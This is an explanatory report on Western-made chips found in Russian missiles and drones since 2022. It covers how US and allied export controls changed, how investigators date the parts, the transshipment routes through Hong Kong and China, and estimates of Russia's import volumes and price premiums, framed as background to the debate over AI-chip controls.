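# Western microchips in Russian weapons after 2022, and what they show about export controls on AI chips

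## Which chips are in question, and what did the export controls forbid?

Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, investigators have taken apart the missiles and drones it fires and found electronic parts from American, European and East Asian companies. One is the TMS320C30, a digital signal processor from the US firm Texas Instruments. It comes from the processor unit of a 9M727, a cruise missile that Russia launches from its Iskander system, and Defense Intelligence of Ukraine's *Missile 9M727 Iskander-K* (2024) lists "1988" among the chip's markings. A digital signal processor does fast arithmetic on streams of sensor readings, and a cruise missile needs a lot of it. The 9M727, for example, has a system for processing radar returns, according to a technical profile by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, which WiredGov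 republished.

Since October 2022, the United States has used rules similar to its controls on Russia to try to keep China from getting AI chips, the high-performance processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. People who argue about AI chips therefore cite the Western chips found in Russian weapons. Some take a Texas Instruments part in a Russian missile as proof that chips get past such rules. Others take it as a reason to pay for better enforcement, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*.

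An export control is a legal rule that bans, or requires a license for, the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. A Western chip found in a Russian weapon is not enough to show whether a control failed. That depends on which rule applied to the chip and its buyer on the day of the sale, and the rules for Russia changed a great deal between 2014 and 2024.

### The parts and their ordinary uses

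"Western" is a loose word here. *Silicon Lifeline*, a RUSI study of captured Russian equipment by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, lists Japan, Taiwan and South Korea among the countries of manufacture, along with the US and several European states.

Processors and microcontrollers run the calculations for guidance and flight control. Programmable logic chips (FPGAs) leave the factory without a fixed function. Buyers configure the circuits themselves, so the same model can serve in a radio or a navigation unit and be reconfigured later for a new task. Memory chips store programs and data. The control unit of Russia's newer Izdeliye-30 cruise missile contains Taiwanese memory chips, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Chips Found in Russia's New Izdeliye-30 Cruise Missile*. Satellite-navigation modules calculate a position from GPS and similar signals.

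Voltage converters are simpler chips that turn a weapon's power supply into the steady voltages its circuits need. A missile needs dozens of them. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, counted 71 in a single Kh-69 cruise missile, some in the infrared sensor and some in the satellite-navigation module. CAR published the count in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), a joint report with the export-control specialist David Hayes.

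Most of these parts are cheap and mass-produced for civilian customers. In *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, Feldstein and Brauer (2024) describe the parts in the Orlan-10, a drone that Russian forces use to find targets. A Texas Instruments chip common in heating and air-conditioning systems powers its generator. Its flight controller uses microcircuits from Freescale, whose parts also go into washing machines and weather stations. Feldstein and Brauer prefer the term "omni-use" to the usual "dual-use" because such parts are used throughout the economy. Chip makers also sell military-grade versions that tolerate high temperatures, but these are harder to get, so Russian engineers protect ordinary chips with heat sinks and thick insulation.

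CAR and Hayes report no evidence that directly supports the popular story that Russia was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for chips. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing in May 2022 that this was happening. Russia can use the kinds of chip found in dishwashers without buying dishwashers.

### 2014 to 2022: rules about military buyers

The US measures that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea were narrow. In August 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted exports of equipment for deepwater, Arctic and shale energy projects (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014), which has little to do with missiles.

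The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russian Sanctions* (2014), a rule issued that September, came closer. It required a licence for anything under US export rules that went to five named defence firms, including the main design bureau of the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey. It also required a licence for sales to five named energy companies, including Gazprom and Rosneft, but only for goods that might be used in deepwater, Arctic offshore or shale projects. Its general provision on military sales to Russia required a licence only if the goods were on a fixed list and the seller knew they were for a military use or user. In December the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) widened a separate control on microprocessors for military use, which applied to chips that could do at least five billion calculations a second.

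The fixed list left out class 3A991 of the US export rules, which holds many of the ordinary chips that fall below the thresholds for stricter treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not add the class until 29 June 2020, in *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020). Before then, the September 2014 rule did not stop a seller from shipping such a chip to a Russian military buyer, unless the buyer was one of the firms BIS had named.

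Even after 2020, the rule depended on what the seller knew. BIS noted that it received only two or three applications a year for military sales to China, Russia and Venezuela, and attributed this to sellers expecting a refusal. But a seller who does not know that the customer supplies a missile plant has no reason to apply, which would explain the low number just as well.

### February 2022: a rule about the whole country

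*Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. It required a licence to send Russia any item in seven of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of controlled goods. The seven categories range from electronics and computers to navigation and aerospace. Sellers now needed a licence even if they knew of no military use. BIS's policy was to refuse applications, except those for a few purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian needs, which it would review case by case. Descartes' *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, a digest of official notices, records that BIS extended the requirement to the whole list in April.

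A rule on exports from American soil would have missed most of the trade, because factories in Asia make so many of the world's chips, including those that American companies design. BIS therefore used a device called the foreign direct product rule. Under it, a foreign-made item falls under US law if it meets two conditions:

- It is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.
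- The seller knows that the item is going to Russia, or into a part or piece of equipment that someone will make there or send there.

A chip made in Taiwan on American-designed machinery can need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. The rule also applies when the chip passes through several countries, if a company in the first one knows that the finished product will end up in Russia. BIS expected this rule to add about 2,000 licence applications a year, compared with 350 for the requirement on listed goods, which is a rough indication of how much of the trade takes place outside the United States.

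BIS wrote a second version for Russian military end users on the Entity List, its public list of restricted buyers. This version covers more goods and allows almost no exceptions, and BIS's policy is to refuse every license application.

### EAR99, and rules that depend on what the seller knows

Some of the American electronics that CAR found in weapons are classed as EAR99, the US category for low-sensitivity goods that need no licence unless the destination, buyer or use is restricted. In February 2022, the country-wide licence requirements excluded EAR99 goods, but the rules for military buyers covered them, except for food and medicine. A US distributor could therefore still lawfully sell an EAR99 part to a Russian lift maker, but needed a licence if it knew the part was for a missile plant.

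BIS narrowed this gap gradually. In February 2023, after Iranian drones had appeared over Ukraine, it brought a group of EAR99 goods under the country-wide foreign product rule, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). It also began controlling goods by customs code, the number a shipper enters on a customs declaration, and added 522 codes at once in June 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A part's legal status can therefore change from one year of the war to the next.

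For goods that no list covers, governments rely on "catch-all" rules, which require a licence when the seller knows, or has learned from the authorities, that the goods are for a forbidden use. The US rule on Russian military buyers works this way. The European Union's version, Article 4.1 of its dual-use regulation, covers several cases, including military use in a country under an arms embargo. CAR and Hayes consider it too narrow for parts like these because it depends on where the end user is, while the usual problem is that someone in the supply chain changes the stated use.

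One European manufacturer, whose signal relay CAR had found in a North Korean missile in Ukraine, said the product is hard to track because it suits many kinds of civilian equipment, carries no serial number and passes through several distributors. The company also said it cannot see who resells the relay online. BIS tries to help by sending companies letters warning that particular customers may be passing goods on to Russia. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, accepted that such interchangeable products are hard to track but still called the industry's efforts "abjectly lacking". It pointed out that banks have to track money, which is even more interchangeable.

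### The common high priority list

The US, the EU, the UK and Japan agreed on a common high priority list to show companies which goods to check most carefully. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50 six-digit customs codes, grouped into tiers by how badly Russian weapons makers need the goods and how easily they could get them elsewhere.

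| Tier | Codes | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits, which Russia can hardly make and few countries produce | Processors and controllers |
| 2 | 5 | Electronics that Russia can partly make but prefers to buy from the US and its partners | Satellite-navigation receivers |
| 3.A | 16 | Other electronic parts, with more suppliers to choose from | Voltage converters |
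| 3.B | 9 | Mechanical and other components | Ball bearings |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Oscilloscopes |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Lathes |

When CAR sorted the components from the wreckage of three types of weapon by tier, more than nine in ten were on the list.

The list of 50 customs codes is a warning to sellers, and the bans themselves are in the regulations. A single code can cover both a microcontroller for a washing machine and a far more powerful processor, and BIS notes that the 50 codes include EAR99 goods as well as controlled ones. The controlled classes include 3A090, which the US created for AI chips. A trade figure for "high priority goods" is therefore not a direct count of missile parts.

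### Who applies the controls

In its first rule, BIS exempted the EU's 27 members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the UK from the foreign product rules because they had committed to similar controls. This coalition has since grown, and CAR and Hayes put it at 39 countries in 2025. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a Kyiv School of Economics series, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) also count South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Norway and Switzerland as members for their analysis.

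China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates do not belong to it. A trader in Hong Kong who sells an American chip to Moscow may not be breaking any local law. The sale can still break US law, which covers resale abroad as well as the first export, but American officials have little direct power over the trader. They can cut the firm off from further US goods by putting it on the Entity List. By August 2024, BIS had added more than 1,000 entities from over 35 countries to the list for suspected links to Russia's military.

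### Four ways into a weapon

A Western-branded chip may have reached a Russian missile in any of four ways, each with different implications for the export controls.

Russian buyers may have acquired a given chip before the 2022 controls. They probably did so with the signal processor marked 1988, although chip makers sometimes print the copyright year of a design, so the mark is better evidence of the model's age than of the individual chip's. CSIS reads the early findings of CAR and RUSI as suggesting that Russia acquired most of the American microelectronics in its weapons before even the 2014 controls. Leakage means that controlled goods reach a buyer whom the controls in force at the time were meant to exclude. A front company's purchase of chips for a missile plant in 2018 may well have been leakage, but from the 2014 controls rather than the 2022 ones.

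The chip may also have been a type that no export control covered when the seller shipped it. Manufacturers and governments have often given this answer to CAR, which sent more than 1,500 requests to trace parts between February 2022 and April 2025. Better enforcement would not have prevented such a sale, because the rules did not cover the chip.

Of the four ways, only diversion after the 2022 controls is leakage from them. A manufacturer sells a chip lawfully, and someone further down the supply chain redirects it to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. CAR and Hayes say this usually happens among distributors, and know of no evidence that manufacturers have shipped missile or drone parts directly to Russia since the invasion.

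The chip may also be counterfeit. CAR has confirmed with brand owners that some of the parts in its collection are fakes, and a chip with a forged Texas Instruments logo is not evidence of where the company's own chips went.

Investigators rarely have a chip's invoice, so they work from the chip itself and its date code, which shows when it was made. A genuine 2023 code rules out a purchase before the invasion, but the chip may be a type that the export controls didn't cover, and date codes can be forged. An older code doesn't prove that the chip reached Russia before the invasion, because a chip made in 2021 can sit in a distributor's warehouse for two years before someone diverts it.

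## What has been found in the weapons, and when were the parts made?

In August 2022 RUSI published *Silicon Lifeline*, then the most detailed public inventory of foreign electronics in Russian weapons. Byrne and colleagues used data on 27 weapons and other military systems that Ukraine had captured or recovered as wreckage between the invasion and the end of June. The systems included cruise missiles, drones, tactical radios and electronic-warfare vehicles. RUSI staff inspected a sample in Ukraine and compared the markings on the parts with manufacturers' product descriptions.

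RUSI found at least 450 kinds of foreign part. At least 318 came from American companies (317 before RUSI corrected a mistake about one firm's nationality), 77 from companies in East Asia and Singapore, and at least 55 from European companies. Ten American chip makers, including Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, accounted for 208. Because RUSI counted kinds of part, a memory chip found in six missiles counts once.

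A missile that explodes leaves only some of its electronics behind, and Byrne and colleagues warn against treating the parts lists for several systems as complete. They also assumed that most of the parts were genuine, but had not yet checked them with X-rays. They were more confident in this assumption because they had seen internal Russian government assessments that stressed a heavy dependence on certain foreign manufacturers.

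### Old chips and earlier controls

The 9M727, the cruise missile with the TMS320C30 processor, contains parts that are decades old. The chips in its radar computer, the Zarya, are dated 1988 to 1990. They include two generations of Texas Instruments signal processors, alongside metal-cased chips from two Soviet makers, Angstrem and Integral. Byrne and colleagues infer that engineers designed and built the system around the end of the Soviet period.

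Another of the missile's computers, the Baget-62-04, processes television images for the final approach to the target. Russia started the Baget line after the Soviet collapse to depend less on foreign suppliers, yet this model contains American programmable logic and memory. A plant in Serpukhov reported making 222 of them for Iskander missiles in 2013. A 9M727 can therefore combine a radar computer from around 1990 with a guidance computer from the 2010s. Some of the newest dated parts in *Silicon Lifeline* come from a Kalibr, a ship-launched cruise missile, and appear to be from 2018 and 2019.

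US export controls covered at least 80 of the 450 kinds of part, and Byrne and colleagues conclude that Russia's arms industry had got around those controls for decades. But some of the 80 may have reached Russia lawfully. Byrne and colleagues treated a part as controlled if it had a classification number on the Commerce Control List, and their notes put several of the examples in class 3A991, including microcontrollers in Russian drones and a memory chip in a handheld navigation set. The general rule on Russian military buyers did not cover that class until June 2020. The count also excludes EAR99 parts, though any that went to Almaz-Antey's main design bureau after September 2014 would have been leakage.

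Whatever the correct number is, it mostly reflects the export controls from before 2022. Ukraine had all 27 systems by the end of June 2022, so a chip bought after the invasion could be in one of them only if Russia had imported it, built it into a weapon and lost the weapon within about four months.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) reported similar findings in the summer of 2022. Its *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* lists more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian manufacturers. Many of the components were made after 2014, so Russia kept buying under the first round of controls. The newest were made in 2021.

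### Dating a missile and dating its chips

CAR's field teams have worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. They photograph wreckage where they find it, record the markings on the weapon and its parts, and enter them in a database called iTrace.

A chip's date code commonly gives the year and week of manufacture, so "2302" would mean the second week of 2023. CAR dated a voltage converter in one attack drone to the week of 9 to 15 January 2023. It also uses the 13-digit production code on a Kh-101, a cruise missile launched from Russian bombers, to infer roughly which quarter the missile was built in.

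Two days after Russia fired a large salvo at Ukraine on 23 November 2022, a team from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined the remains of two Kh-101 missiles that had hit Kyiv. *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) puts the production of one between July and September 2022 and of the other in October or November. CAR describes both as at most two months old, but the codes alone establish this only for the second, since the first could have left the factory as early as July. Later finds support the broader conclusion that Russia was firing missiles soon after making them. In December 2023 CAR added seven more Kh-101s from attacks over the previous year. Russia had fired three of them within two months of production and another three within three months.

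Russia was still building cruise missiles under the 2022 controls, but it may have used chips it had bought before them. Most of the parts that CAR had been able to date in Russian weapons by then were made between 2014 and 2021. Byrne and colleagues write that the Russian military had in many cases bought at least ten years' worth of parts for its most important systems in advance. In an account of a Kalibr teardown, the EurAsian Times (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry still believed in June 2026 that Russia had not used up its stocks from before the sanctions.

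CAR interprets the short gap between factory and launch as a likely sign of strain in production and in the supply of components. But the Kh-101s that hit Kyiv earlier in 2022 were made in 2018 and 2019, so Russia may simply have fired most of its older missiles and begun using new ones as they arrived. It would do that however many chips it had in stock.

### Missiles and drones

By 2025 CAR had documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine. In their paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, CAR and Hayes break down a sample of 3,211 components from Russian missiles and drones:

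| | Foreign | Russian | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 52.5% | 36.2% | 11.2% |
| Drones | 67.7% | 7.4% | 24.9% |

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian attack drone that Russia now also builds itself as the Geran-2. CAR examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 of these drones, documented between 2022 and 2024. It identified the brand of just over 1,400 components, and all but 15 of those came from companies outside Russia and Iran.

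Not all the foreign parts are Western. The voltage converter made in January 2023 was in an Iranian-built Shahed drone that Ukraine recovered on 22 April that year, so it went from the factory to Ukraine in about three months. This is some of the best evidence of a fast supply line for new parts, but the converter's maker is based in China and may not have broken any coalition rule by selling it.

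### The Kh-69

CAR's most detailed case is a Kh-69, a newer air-launched cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered near Kyiv on 28 August 2024. Marks on the missile show that Russia built it between April and June that year. Investigators found almost 800 intact components, and the breakdown by year of manufacture covers 466 of them. Russian parts made up 29% of those dated 2021, 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024.

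Russia has probably replaced some of the foreign chips it lost access to with its own, though perhaps on a smaller scale than it first appears. Russian companies had made 30 of the 39 power transistors that CAR recovered from the on-board computer and thermal camera, but only 20 of the missile's 71 voltage converters. Russia therefore seems to have got further with some kinds of part than with others.

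But the percentages overstate the change. A Russian factory can deliver a transistor to a missile plant within weeks, while a foreign chip may spend a year or more with distributors. The newest parts in a missile from spring 2024 would therefore be mostly Russian even if nothing had changed in 2022. The same breakdown for a missile built before the invasion would help separate the effect of delivery times from any change since 2022, but CAR and Hayes don't give one.

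Russian components from 2023 made up 45% of the missile's documented parts, or about 210 of the 466. If those were 90% of all the parts from that year, only about two dozen parts from 2023 were foreign. Some of these may be Belarusian, because CAR also found Belarusian parts in the missile. Slightly more than half of the 466 parts were foreign, so the great majority of the foreign parts must be from 2022 or earlier. The date codes can't show whether Russia bought those parts before or after the invasion.

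### The finds of 2026

Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a database of foreign parts on a platform called War&Sanctions, and its specialists add to it as they study new samples, according to UNN's *Specialists of the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine showed components of Russian weapons*. By August 2026 the specialists had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 weapons systems, according to *Foreign technology is killing Ukrainians* (2026) by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency.

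The increase from RUSI's 450 kinds of parts in 27 systems mostly reflects four more years of work on more than seven times as many systems, rather than a surge in leakage. The total is cumulative, and a chip from 1988 adds as much to it as one from 2025.

A list of parts also doesn't measure how many chips Russia is importing. CAR documented roughly 100 components per Shahed. Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones in August 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence officials cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones*. At 100 components each, that month's production would need about a million parts, but it would add no new kinds of parts to the list if the designs stayed the same.

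The dates on the newest parts are better evidence. James Byrne of RUSI told a US Senate subcommittee in February 2024 that many components in recently recovered systems had been made recently, but he gave no figures (Byrne 2024). Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, was more specific in a briefing published on the Ukrainian president's website. He said that parts made in 2025 were still entering Russia from the United States, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and China, and that parts made in 2026 might appear within weeks. Vlasiuk's job is to press for tougher sanctions, but he also volunteered that one Dutch company's components had disappeared from the Shaheds after Ukraine worked with manufacturers and law enforcement abroad.

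Parts made in 2026 were found in a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone. The reports originate from Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026). A specialist from a Ukrainian army engineering regiment had examined a nearly intact computer from wreckage in the Poltava region. According to InternetUA's summary, *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026), the investigators identified 105 components, at least 80 of them from American companies. Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor, which Texas Instruments bought in 2011, accounted for 61. The investigators found no Russian parts in the computer.

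InternetUA reports a 2026 date only for "some components", and up to 25 of the 105 components were not American. The find is good evidence that Russia was getting new foreign parts in 2026, but weaker evidence that those parts were American, which is how the story has come to be told.

Russia also makes the parts harder to identify and date. Someone had tried to scrape the markings off many of the processors in the computer. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia uses lasers to remove factory markings from Western parts, according to ForUA's *Росія не може виробляти сучасні дрони без іноземних технологій* (2026). Investigators can't date a chip without legible markings, and often can't include it in the count by country. If Russia mainly erases the markings on Western parts, the published figures understate the number of Western parts.

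Recent evidence on ballistic missiles shows more about where the parts came from than when they were made. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, analysed the inertial navigation system of the Iskander-M's 9M723 ballistic missile and found that 78% of its microelectronics were of US origin (B4Ukraine, *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*). In August 2026 Vlasiuk showed reporters parts from Iskander missiles and from missiles fired by S-400 launchers. He called the United States "the leader" among the countries of origin and said that ballistic missiles need especially high-quality parts (Livingstone 2026, *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*).

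Vlasiuk's remarks don't establish the stronger claim, made elsewhere, that Russian missile makers moved away from American chips and have now returned to them. Showing that would require counts for the same missile over several years, with the American share falling and then rising. The closest evidence comes from a Ukrainian briefing on Russian air attacks, which Odessa Journal reported. A speaker named Zaruba said that debris from 2024 and 2025 showed a shift from general-purpose civilian chips to specialised components, usually bought through Asia. That shift could have happened without any change in the American share.

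### Why the American share varies so much

The reported share of parts made by American companies ranges from a third to more than three quarters, partly because each figure is a share of a different total.

| Source | Share of what? | American |
|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues | Kinds of foreign part in 27 systems | 71% |
| CAR and Hayes | All parts in Russian missiles and drones, including Russian and unidentified ones | about 33% |
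| Ukrainian figure from 2024, in Livingstone | Foreign parts in missiles | about 70% |
| NAKO, in B4Ukraine | Microelectronics in one Iskander-M navigation system | 78% |
| Militarnyi | Identified parts in one Geran-4 computer | 76% |

CAR's figure is lower than RUSI's and Ukraine's mainly because it is a share of all parts, including Russian and unidentified ones. Foreign parts make up 52.5% of CAR's missile sample and 67.7% of its drone sample. If a third of all parts are American, the American share of foreign parts is between about half and just under two thirds, which closes most of the gap. This calculation is rough because the one-third figure covers everything CAR documented, while the other two cover only a sample.

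A country's share of the parts also depends on whether one component or the whole weapon is examined. The 76% figure for the Geran-4 covers a single computer. Ukrainian military intelligence puts the Chinese share of the whole drone at about a third, according to ForUA, which leaves at most about two thirds for American parts.

Some of the remaining difference between the counts depends on who owns the brand. RUSI lists Cypress Semiconductor, whose memory chips appear in several of the missiles, among its ten leading American manufacturers, although Germany's Infineon bought Cypress in 2020. CAR counts the marks of "US-owned companies", so it could classify the same chip as German.

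None of these figures measures what American factories produced, because plants abroad make many of the chips that American companies design. Sometimes the brand owner never sold the chip. CEPA's *Western Chips Power Russia's War* lists counterfeits among Russia's sources, along with chips that contract factories make beyond what the brand owner ordered. These extra chips can be identical to the genuine product, including the logo, but the brand owner would have no record of their sale.

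## How do the chips reach Russia, and what have the controls cost it?

When CAR traces a component, it asks the manufacturer who bought that batch, then tries to follow the part from one buyer to the next. CAR and Hayes report that these traces cover hundreds of supply chains for parts from different makers, and that many lead to the same handful of large distributors. Better checks at those few companies could therefore affect a lot of the trade. Appearing in many traces doesn't make a distributor complicit, because a firm that sells a large share of the world's chips will turn up often even if it is as careful as its competitors.

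### From the manufacturer to the arms plant

In CAR's most complete trace, a European company sold components to a distributor in Hong Kong in two shipments, in December 2017 and April 2021. The exports were legal, and the records listed three wholesalers in China as the customers. In 2024 CAR found the components in the navigation systems of North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine. One of the wholesalers had been going to China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, so a check on the customer might have raised suspicion.

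Russian manufacturers also buy through China. KB Navis makes the SN-99, a satellite-navigation unit that CAR has found in several types of Russian missile. The company used to buy navigation equipment from a subsidiary in Europe. Those purchases stopped immediately after February 2022, and its trade in navigation equipment and microelectronics with one company in China rose sharply. China and Hong Kong had already supplied a significant share of its imports before the war.

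Trade records like these give the seller's location but not always the maker's. KB Navis may have switched to Chinese equipment, which would be substitution, or it may be buying Western equipment from a Chinese trader. The latter would be transshipment, which means routing goods to their real destination through a third country. JSC Morion, whose oscillators CAR has found in Iskander-M, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles, does use transshipment. Companies in Europe, North America and Asia send goods to a firm in China, which ships them on to Russia. When CAR and Hayes described this route in 2025, the United States had sanctioned the Chinese firm but the EU had not.

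Most of the traders have no direct link to the Russian state and are motivated by profit. Hong Kong suits them because a company there needs no physical office and its owner can live elsewhere. About 38% of the suppliers examined in StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) opened after the invasion began. *Russia imports US chips crucial for weapons production* (Krolik and Mozur, 2024) describes a Hong Kong office that at least four such companies shared. It looked unoccupied, and nobody answered the door.

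Some of these firms have closer ties to Russia. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, a Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) study, that Tordan Industries, also in Hong Kong, sold Russia $16.5 million worth of Analog Devices and Texas Instruments products in the first ten months of 2023. They also found a Russian company at Tordan's address that helps Russian businesses operate in China and Hong Kong and offers services to nominal shareholders. The United States, the EU and Switzerland have all sanctioned Tordan. The Hong Kong government has said it will enforce only United Nations sanctions, according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia’s war in Ukraine* (2026).

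Arms plants rarely appear as buyers in the customs records. They get their chips from Russian importers such as TestKomplekt, which brought in about $25 million of sensitive parts in 2023. In emails obtained by the Kyiv Independent, TestKomplekt told a subsidiary of the state electronics group Ruselectronics that it could still supply American-branded chips, but at new prices. Another supplier promised chips through unnamed "foreign partners", with delivery several months late.

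Bilousova and colleagues used records of individual shipments to find where coalition countries were still involved. The table shows these countries' share, by value, of Russia's imports of goods on the common high priority list from January to October 2023.

| What was in a coalition country? | Share of imports |
|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company behind the product | 43.9% |
| Factory | 20.9% |
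| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% |
| Place of final shipment to Russia | 4.8% |

Customs officers in coalition countries could therefore have stopped less than 5% of this trade at the last border before Russia. Nearly half of the trade came from companies subject to coalition law, but most of them had sold the goods several steps earlier in the supply chain. Some of the trade may have been legal, because the controls have exemptions.

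### How much Russia still imports

Bilousova and colleagues measured two groups of goods. "Battlefield goods" are the 45 customs codes then on the priority list. "Critical components" are 485 narrower codes that KSE selected, leaving out some mostly civilian goods, such as smartphones, and adding others that matter to the arms industry. The figures are monthly averages.

| | Jan 2021–Feb 2022 | Mar–Jul 2022 | Aug–Dec 2022 | Jan–Oct 2023 | Change from first period to last |
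|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield goods | $1.04bn | $0.57bn | $1.04bn | $0.93bn | −10.0% |
| Critical components | $3.21bn | $1.69bn | $2.41bn | $2.29bn | −28.8% |

Even the 10% fall may be too generous to the controls. The first period includes the last three months of 2021, when Russia was stocking up and its imports of battlefield goods averaged $1.59 billion a month. Without those months, the earlier average drops to about $0.89 billion, roughly what Russia was importing in 2023. (The study's ten-month total for 2023, $8.77 billion, also works out at $0.88 billion a month rather than $0.93 billion.)

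In KSE's first two trackers of 2026, by contrast, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the value of Russia's imports of priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period and had not returned to its pre-war level. China's share had risen from about 25–30% to 75–85%, and direct exports from the coalition had almost disappeared.

The gap between 10% and more than half has much more to do with the data than with the lists of goods, since the trackers used 50 codes and the earlier study 45. (The 29% fall refers to a much broader list.) Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the unofficial shipment records that KSE had relied on became incomplete after 2023. The trackers therefore used the exports that other countries reported sending to Russia. Those countries have a reason to obscure such sales, because the coalition threatens their companies with sanctions.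 The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's priority goods in 2023, publishes no figures at this level of detail. Risinger and Hilgenstock warned that their method would undercount.

The undercount was large. The third edition, KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (October 2026), compared the official figures with individual import records. Hong Kong's reported exports of priority goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the paper estimates that actual exports may have roughly doubled. The import records suggested that trade in electronics was three to four times what Hong Kong had reported. Counting the additional trade through Hong Kong lowered China's estimated share to about 50–70%.

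KSE now estimates that Russia's total imports of priority goods may have matched or exceeded the pre-war level in 2023, before declining in 2024. This agrees with its January 2024 study and weakens the claim that imports had already fallen by more than half. The 2024 decline is less certain than the 2023 recovery, because some of the apparent decline could come from gaps in the later shipment records.

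The revision matters most for chips. In the second tracker, computer-controlled machine tools were the only tier whose imports to Russia had risen. With the shipment records added, microelectronics became the only tier whose estimated imports had stayed above the pre-war level throughout. However, KSE's estimates are in dollars, and Russia may be paying more for fewer chips.

### What Russia pays

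A price premium is how much more Russia pays than other buyers for the same kind of good, so a 100% premium means Russia pays twice as much. It differs from a price rise, which compares what Russia pays now with what it paid before.

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated premiums, and the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies calculated price rises. Fortune (2025), The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* covered the institute's study. Bilousova and colleagues used volume data for most imports from two American chip makers to calculate how the average price per unit had changed.

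| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays China for priority goods, against what China's other customers pay | Premium of about 300% in 2025 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all suppliers for priority goods, against the world price | Premium below 50% for most of the war |
| Bank of Finland, in The Moscow Times | Chinese export-controlled goods sold to Russia, 2024 against 2021 | 87% rise |
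| Bank of Finland, in Ukrinform | Export-controlled goods from 14 countries, 2024 against 2021 | 75% rise |
| Bilousova and colleagues | Analog Devices products, 2023 against before the invasion | About 2.2 times the price |
| Bilousova and colleagues | Texas Instruments products, 2023 against before the invasion | About 2.6 times the price |

Russia pays its main supplier a premium of 300% but an overall premium of less than 50%. Both figures can be true because they have different benchmarks. For illustration, suppose China sells a part to most customers for $1, the world price is $3 and Russia pays $4. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Russia also pays its non-Chinese suppliers little or no premium for two valuable tiers of electronics, which lowers the average.

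The 300% figure is a poor guide to what Russia pays for chips. Tiers 1 and 2, which cover the integrated circuits and much of the other electronics, have the smallest premiums of any goods Russia buys from China. The premium on machine tools is close to 300% because Russia has few other suppliers. Russia also paid China a premium in 2021, before the controls, perhaps because it wanted better goods or bought too little to get a discount. The overall premium declined in 2025 (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*).

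Risinger and Hilgenstock say that their results depend heavily on choices of method, such as how to treat extreme prices, and they do not claim that the controls caused the premium. The official trade figures they used also miss much of the chip trade through Hong Kong, where the markup could be quite different.

The Bank of Finland's study, which compares prices over time more clearly, found that prices of controlled imports rose by 75% between 2021 and 2024 while prices of uncontrolled ones stayed flat, as one would expect if the controls were responsible. News reports disagree about what another figure in the study, a 9% price rise, refers to. Fortune describes it as the rise for sanctioned goods from countries other than China, and The Moscow Times as the rise for similar goods shipped to countries other than Russia. The Moscow Times' version fits better with the 25–55% increase the study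 found for sanctioned goods from Turkey.

Price rises for individual chip brands are more relevant, and Bilousova and colleagues attribute those for Analog Devices and Texas Instruments products partly to middlemen. A shipment can pass through as many as five, and each takes a margin. But chip prices had also risen across the market, and Russia may have been buying more advanced models. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, also found in 2024 that Russia was paying nearly double for some chips.

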